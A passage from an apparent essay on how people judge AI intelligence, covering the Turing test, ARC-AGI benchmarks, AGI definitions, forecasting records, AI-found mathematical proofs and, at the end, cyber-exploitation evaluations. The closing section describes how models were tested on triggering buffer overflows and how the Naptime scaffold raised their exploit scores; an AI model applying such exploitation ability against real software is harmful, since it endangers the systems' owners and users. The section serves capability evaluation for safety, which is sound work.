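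The reactions were less measured. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, described Turing's imagined machine that could pass as human and wrote that "that future is here". Robotics researchers in Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* granted that language models had passed the Turing test by many measures, but concluded that Turing's idea was false. They think language skill without a body is not enough for intelligence.

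For decades before a machine passed the Turing test, philosophers and computer scientists objected that human judges are easily fooled. Those critics can still reject the test without changing their position, even though rejecting it after a machine has passed looks suspicious. But someone who said in 2015 that no machine could pass without understanding what it was saying needs to explain whether they now think GPT-4.5 has that understanding or think they were wrong about the test.

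Fixing the terms in advance avoids some of this. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their rules require each judge to interview each candidate for two hours, so passing a five-minute test would not settle the bet.

### The AI effect and legitimate revision

The AI historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people dismiss a system as just computation once they understand it. Jones and Bergen's interrogators may have been showing this tendency, known as the AI effect, when they asked about feelings and weekend plans instead of chess and arithmetic.

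The pattern is real, but it doesn't show who is mistaken. People who dropped chess as a sign of general intelligence after Deep Blue had learned something about chess. Psychologists also revise tests that humans have passed, as Mitchell describes, and they can do so without trying to protect a belief that the subjects are unintelligent. In 2007 a team reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. Five years later, other researchers noticed that the climbing puppet bounced when it reached the top with help. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The first team challenged this experiment, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

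Four questions help to separate this kind of revision from goalpost shifting.

1. Did the person endorse the old test in advance? Someone who never accepted it is free to ignore the result.
2. Do they openly withdraw the old claim? A critic can say that chess turned out not to need general intelligence, but should add that they used to think it did.
3. Does the new test make a fresh prediction that could fail? *Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 blog post, takes this idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and a telescope found Neptune there. Ptolemy's followers instead kept adding circles to their model to fit what they had already seen.
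4. Would people meet it? A standard for human-level intelligence that most humans fail is too high.

A revision can do well on one question and badly on another, and the answers may differ between two people who propose the same new test.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good test case for these questions because their designers have replaced them twice and plan to do so again. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a familiar kind of task shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His first benchmark consisted of coloured grid puzzles, and ConceptARC, described earlier, is a simpler variant of it. The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series.

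| Version | Task | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 5% | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (2025 contest winner) | 91.25% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, with its developer's memory features) |

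The contests restrict computing power, so their winning scores are not directly comparable with those of the largest commercial models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per task, whereas o3 had needed an estimated $5,000. By December 2026, Frieder (2026) had described, in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, a system that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using an open model on four modest graphics processors.

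In ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. In the spring, the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

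ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this isn't goalpost shifting. It also admitted that it had been wrong to expect even a successful AI to need many more actions than a person to work out a game. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median among those who finished, so Astra was compared with the more successful players.

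*Summits and Goalposts* argues in advance that a fourth version would be legitimate, because each new benchmark makes a claim about what current systems lack, which developers can try to disprove. That seems right for the first three versions. Mitchell's finding that models often solved such puzzles with unintended rules gave the designers a reason besides the high scores to revise the first version.

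The fourth is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it should appear early in 2027 and will test the "invention gap", the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Many intelligent people have never had an idea that was new to the world. If the designers test the public again and most people pass, the benchmark will still measure a gap between AI and ordinary human ability. If only inventors pass, the designers should say that it measures something else.

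The early scores, which were below 1%, also misled people who took them as evidence of a deep inability. Astra proved them wrong about five months later. Designers who look for tasks that current models fail will always find a large gap at launch, and the size of that gap is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

Astra's score depended heavily on memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 62.7% in this set-up, and 99.9% when it could also keep its private reasoning from one move to the next. With the reasoning setting turned off, it scored 35.2% in the standard set-up and 96.7% with the extra memory. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the standard set-up and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

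The standard set-up is useful for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed in it. But the set-up with more memory is fairer for comparing models with people, because human players did not forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize publishes both scores with clear labels, so readers can choose the one that suits their purpose.

### Companies and their definitions

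AGI originally meant something like a flexible, general mind, in contrast to programs that did one job. Later definitions vary widely. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose scheme is discussed in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), rated language models as "Emerging AGI" and said that no released system had reached the next level, "Competent AGI".

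Morris and colleagues stated their levels openly, but the name of the lowest one, "Emerging AGI", makes it easy to exaggerate. A company could truthfully use it to advertise a system that most people would not call AGI.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to count artificial general intelligence (AGI) as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's newest technology at that point. A profit target is easy to check, which is useful in a contract, but it is a poor test of intelligence because a narrow program that chose profitable advertisements could meet it and no human could. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

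OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". That August he said AGI was "not a super useful term". Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* lists him among the developers who have walked back promises of imminent AGI. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has also argued that the term is less useful now that systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Their point is good, but because Altman, unlike Toner, had used the term to make a promise, he should also say what he had promised and whether he still expects it.

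Forecasters also change their dates. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. In January 2026 he predicted much the same thing by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. Revising a forecast is sensible, but a forecaster who simply gives a new date gets attention twice and never has to admit being wrong. The same objection applies to critics who raise the standard each time an AI system meets it.

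### The dispute in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that AGI has already arrived. It starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Co-author Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.

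Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes Chen and colleagues' argument at length. They argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think that current models are clearly past it.

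They then reject several extra requirements for general intelligence. Models rarely act unless a user asks them to, but an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does to learn a concept, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

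These replies are brief, and philosophers criticized them in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet Chen and colleagues call it biased to include tasks that involve moving a body. Will Conner, who said he was no expert, noted that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. The chess example is also based only on final skill, whereas by Chollet's definition the master who learned in one year is more intelligent.

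Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI as good performance on tests, when it used to mean flexible and reliable behaviour in new situations. Marcus can fairly say he has kept to that standard, as he told Alexander in 2022. But Chen and colleagues use an ordinary definition, which they did not invent to suit current models.

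Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that benchmark scores often overstate how well systems cope with ordinary work. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite two 2023 studies of workplace tasks, which cannot describe the systems of 2026, and a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. As radiology showed, slow economic change can have causes other than weak software. They also describe the proofs that AI had found by early 2026 as merely rapid searches through existing techniques, but AI has since proved theorems that make this harder to argue.

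Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. He writes that we know a language model works by statistical prediction, and that this explains its behaviour without assuming that it understands. He would accept AGI only if the mechanism a system's builders gave it could not fully explain its behaviour. No machine could meet that standard, since whatever it did would follow from its mechanism. People might not meet it either if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. Brooks's complaint about "just computation" applies to this argument.

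The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better case for treating people and machines differently. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle supply the replies in any typed conversation, but nobody would call the table intelligent. Behaviour alone therefore does not prove intelligence, and it is reasonable to consider what produced the behaviour. Maudlin wrote that we can usually recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but would be foolish to trust a glance if we knew that skilled people had been making imitation fruit.

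Maudlin is asking for the same kind of calculation as in the earlier worked example, but with a higher probability that a system without the ability would pass. The philosopher Ned Block described a table of stored answers in 1981, so this objection isn't goalpost shifting. Evidence can still count against it. A model that masters a game it has never seen is less likely to be relying on stored answers, and ARC-AGI-3 gave much stronger evidence of this in September than anyone had in February. Chen and colleagues may have reached the right conclusion before they had enough evidence for it.

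Much of this dispute would survive even if everyone agreed on what the models can do.

| Disagreement | Facts or the word? | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether models cope reliably with unfamiliar problems | Facts | New tests and ordinary, untidied work |
| Whether they use general methods or stored patterns | Facts | Altered problems and studies of their inner workings |
| Whether general intelligence requires goals of one's own | The word | A definition, since both sides agree that models mostly wait for a request |
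| Whether it requires a body | The word | A definition |
| Whether it means matching a typical adult or the best expert in every field | The word | A definition |
| Whether a fully explained mechanism can be intelligent | Mostly the word | Philosophical argument |

Another philosophical reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), criticizes the question Chen and colleagues ask more than their answer, and notes that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The difference matters a good deal to forecasts. A prediction of AGI by 2030 came true months ago by Chen and colleagues' standard, but AI still has some way to go to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, since even the best model fails most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

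## Forecasts and claims about AI in mathematics

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether an answer is correct even when they disagree about what intelligence is, so mathematics is a good field for measuring how far forecasts about AI missed, and in which direction. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest with cash prizes for predicting progress on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems that his group had released. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on it.

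Contestants predicted what the best score on each benchmark would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in a year after the predictions.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
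| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the ranges the forecasters had considered 90% likely. They expected the MATH score to rise by about 6 percentage points in the first year, but it rose by 43. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025.

### Why the forecasters missed

Some people had reasoned only from models' low score on MATH. At least one told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The contestants were more careful and expected the score to rise more than sevenfold in four years, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic at the time. But they were wrong about the speed of progress and too confident in their predictions.

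The 6.9% was also a poor starting point for a forecast. Few people had tested models on MATH by then, and the published results did not use chain of thought. Google's Minerva, which reached 50.3%, was a much larger model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its steps and took the most common answer from many attempts. Some of the rise therefore came from better elicitation, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores.

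Luck made the miss look worse, because Google released Minerva's result on the day the question closed. Low prizes, about $20 per person per question, may also have contributed, as may the contest website's limit on how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to a forecasting team with a good record, which faced no such limit. The team gave only about a one in four chance that any system would beat 50.3% even by 2026.

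Forecasters learned from this. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the forecast he had published a year earlier.

### A gold medal at the Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting many kinds of events. Among other things, participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

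In July 2025, a month after Apple's Tower of Hanoi paper, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for a gold medal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to this outcome and to three benchmark results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
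|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated the results, and the superforecasters did worse. The experts considered the Olympiad result about 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did (8.6 / 2.3), so by Bayes' rule it should shift an observer's odds towards the experts' view by that factor. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives about 65, but that would be right only if the four results were independent. Better language models raised all four scores together, so the rows are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

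Lack of information explains part of it. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva came out around the time they answered, and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it.

Forecasters' habit of expecting little change may explain more. Over all 38 questions that the institute could grade, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting little change works well for most questions about world affairs but badly for a technology that is improving quickly, whether or not the forecaster has any theory about what machines can't do.

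By 2025 people who followed the subject were less surprised. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 21 people answered the August 2024 question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, with a median answer of December 2025. Before the competition, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, from the research group Epoch AI, set out which results would be informative and pointed out that models were already close to gold. The group's later verdict, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, was consistent with this. One public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved a medium-difficulty problem when allowed four attempts, although it earned only partial credit on two easier ones.

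### Forecasts that were too high

The people in the tournament were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Both technologies depend on building expensive plants, whereas one successful model is enough to set a benchmark record.

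Some forecasts about AI were also too high. Steinhardt's contestants overestimated progress on the altered-image benchmark, the only one of his four that measured resistance to deliberate deception. Open Philanthropy's 2023 review of Metaculus forecasts cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that people expected faster progress than occurred.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares what happened with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people at the end of 2024. Half of the respondents thought that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so this group was especially likely to expect too much.

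| Question about the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

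Two rows have a second starting figure because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey. The announcement helped respondents forecast FrontierMath scores, but their median was still remarkably accurate. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of the benchmark's problems were flawed. Based on OpenAI's later count of those problems, a model using only the information given could hardly have scored above 84%. Respondents also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

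These results don't show that AI always beats forecasts. Forecasters underestimated test scores most in 2022, when they had to extrapolate from very low scores and few attempts. With more data, people who followed AI closely predicted benchmarks fairly well, but made larger mistakes about money and public opinion.

### GPT-5 and the "open" Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, some with cash prizes. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a list of them online and marks each as open or solved.

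In October 2025 OpenAI staff used GPT-5 to search for solutions to Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

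Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers by other people who had solved the problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the claim embarrassing, Weil deleted his post, and staff who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

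W. Ross Ashby had made a similar mistake decades earlier, when he credited a computer with inventing a proof that Pappus already knew. In both cases, nobody checked whether the result was new before repeating the story. The Decoder points out that the confusion also hid GPT-5's real success in finding existing solutions, which is hard because they are scattered across old papers that use inconsistent terms. Bloom said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough".

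Critics then made too much of the blunder. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". A false announcement is good evidence that a company is careless about what it announces, but very weak evidence about what its next model will be able to prove.

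### From false alarms to real solutions

The same mistake happened again at Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price posted what they believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem found entirely by an AI. A few hours later, someone noticed that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. Barreto admitted the error and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

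Ten days later, the pair had a solution to another problem, number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. The same month, a Google DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. The model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In January, the assumption that an AI's "solution" was really an old one was still right more often than not. It was out of date by May, when another DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems.

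Bloom wrote that the early solutions had led people "to wrongly assume" that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and unsolved only for lack of attention. Partly in response, he published a list of ten important Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, and an AI solved one of them a month later.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. A grid scaled differently does a little better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. He proposed that the maximum number of pairs is below *n*^1.001, or *n* raised to any other fixed power above 1, once *n* is large enough.

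OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements contain more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model constructed them with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. It came 59 years after the deadline in Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction.

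OpenAI prepared this announcement much better than the one in October. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and published their comments alongside it in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). The earlier episode still shaped the coverage. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a TechCrunch report that mentioned Weil's false claim in its second sentence, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* raised it under the heading "Why this claim faces scrutiny". Initial suspicion was reasonable, but the nine mathematicians had already scrutinized the argument. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* also mentioned the October claim and added that OpenAI appeared to have been more careful this time.

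The mathematicians debated how much the result showed. Timothy Gowers, of Cambridge and the Collège de France, first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and felt "a big relief" when he learned that it had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer trying many constructions and getting lucky. He stressed that he was not saying the model had done this.

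Gowers drew the distinction before he had seen the solution, and he made a prediction that could fail, both of which count against reading this as goalpost shifting. He expected AI to soon solve many problems in ways that would be "hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". He also said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Jacob Tsimerman, who had himself tried and failed to find a counterexample, warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

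Daniel Litt, another of the nine, wrote that AI's impact on his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, had so far been minimal, but that he did not expect this to last long.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

It lasted two months. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a message that supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Suppose such a map is reversible locally, meaning that inputs close to one another always give different outputs. The conjecture was that the map must then be reversible everywhere. Alpöge had used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map for which this is false:

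F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

A reader can check half of the claim by hand. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first part of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two parts are zero. The two inputs give the same output, so the map is not reversible. The other half of the claim is that the map is locally reversible, which is true if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero. A longer but routine calculation shows that it is always −2.

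Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the verification "extremely quick" but thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. As many as 1,329 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, so a lucky guess is an implausible explanation. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or more dimensions and remains open in two.

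On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Formal verification was hardly necessary for a three-line formula, but it was essential for the proof that Alpöge released in November.

### How a computer checks a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof, found with Claude, that no person could read in a reasonable time. Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel checks each step, so mathematicians can trust the conclusion without following the argument.

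People still have to check what the program proved. The code might prove a subtly different theorem, or rely on an extra assumption that someone has slipped in. A bug in the kernel might let a false step through. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that nine days before the mathematicians who maintain Lean gave their verdict, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof of this kind. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers yes to all four.

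1. Is the statement correct? The Riemann hypothesis was already written out in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it. Alpöge could not word it to suit the proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same result.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
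4. Is the proof valid? Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. All this took about a day. On the morning of the announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, published Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, "all human, with no AI". An expert had been studying it for months, and Vakil could say only that it was "so far looking good".

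Some invented numbers show how much this changes the evidence. Mathematicians have seen many failed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, so suppose that only one announced proof in a thousand is correct. A referee who approves 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones reads a new one and approves it. The probability that it is correct rises only to

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%.

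Now suppose that a computer check always accepts a correct proof and accepts a wrong one only once in a million times. After it accepts the proof, the probability that the proof is correct is about 99.9%, so it hardly matters whether the person making the claim has exaggerated before. A reader could then accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true without trusting Anthropic or deciding what Weil's post in October 2025 implies about AI companies.

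### Who did the work

A kernel checks that each step is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it, so other evidence is needed about what the people contributed.

| Result in 2026 | How others checked it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance problem | Nine mathematicians read the proof | Chose the problem, then simplified and strengthened the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture | Direct calculation | Akhil Mathew prompted the question, and Alpöge worked on it with Claude |
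| Riemann hypothesis | Lean and several independent kernels | Alpöge guided the approach until near the end |

The model worked on the unit distance problem without human help once it had the question. People improved the result afterwards. The model's proof gave no value for δ, while the simplified version in the companion paper gives one of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, then raised it to 0.014.

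Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof describes a closer partnership. The two had found a simple setting in which the key ideas worked, and Alpöge steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then took the lead and made suggestions that Alpöge found astonishing. This is strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert in number theory, but weaker evidence of what it would do for someone who couldn't steer it. Expert guidance is not always necessary, however. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price solved a problem about sets of whole numbers by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the question. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such answers.

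Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether the theorem is new. A correct proof of Barreto and Price's first problem would have passed the check, although Erdős had settled the problem decades before. Nobody needed to ask whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be new, but for an obscure problem someone still has to search the literature.

A valid proof does not necessarily bring understanding. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed the proof by computer and later confirmed a much shorter version of 76,000 lines. His draft guide for human readers is already 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen statements it does not prove.

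### How the systems do on other problems

OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its May announcement described the one success and gave no score for the rest. The DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353, or about 2.5%. That rate is low, but the ability is remarkable because no person was known to have solved any of those problems. In August 2026, Bloom's list still had 652 open problems, compared with 565 that people or machines had solved. The success rate may be lower elsewhere in mathematics, because most Erdős problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which Quanta Magazine describes as more accessible to language models than other areas.

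Soon after the Jacobian announcement, a blogger asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, and wrote up the answer in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026). Claude replied that the question was mistaken because nobody had found a counterexample, although its own maker had discovered one. The most likely explanation is that its training data was older than the news. The answer shows that Claude can be confidently out of date, which matters to anyone who relies on it for facts, but it is not evidence about whether Claude can do mathematics.

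## Hacking tests and the effect of better elicitation

Hacking attempts, like proofs in Lean, are often easy to check, for example by seeing whether a program crashes. Researchers can therefore put more effort into testing the same model again and be fairly sure whether it did better. This matters for safety because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model can't hack may release it without safeguards.

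### Meta's test and Google's retest

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta, 2024) measured how well language models could exploit flaws in software. The team wrote code that generated short programs, each with a deliberate flaw, and asked models for an input that would trigger it. Most of the programs were generated at random, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Each test also had a known solution, unlike some of the river-crossing puzzles Apple used.

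One group of tests involved buffer overflows. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for some input, and if it doesn't check the length, an input that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to that memory. The model had to change a neighbouring number to a value within a given range. It earned half a mark for changing the number at all and a full mark for getting it within the range.

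Most models scored zero on these tests, and GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. Bhatt and colleagues noticed that models that were better at coding scored higher, and they expected further improvement. But they concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, objected that the test seemed "unrealistically difficult". The model had to read a whole program and reply with only the input, without writing out any reasoning. Human researchers form a guess, run the program to test it, and try again.

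Glazunov and Brand therefore built Naptime, a scaffold (software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). It let a model reason at length, look up parts of the code, do calculations in Python and watch the program run. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt, and an automatic check confirmed any success. These are the scores on the buffer overflow tests.

| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
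|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Repeated attempts alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20, and the whole gain came from half marks for changing the number without hitting the range. A model could earn a half mark by guessing a suitable length, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 however many guesses the model made. With Naptime's tools and room for reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 on a single attempt, and to 1.00 with further attempts. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the reasoning and how much from the tools, because Naptime added both at once.

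Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00. That compares an average attempt in Meta's paper with the best of several attempts in their own. With one attempt each, the improvement is about 14 times (0.71 / 0.05), and with 20 attempts each it is 5 times (1.00 / 0.20).

The models did poorly partly because Meta's prompt did not tell them that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score with Naptime rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

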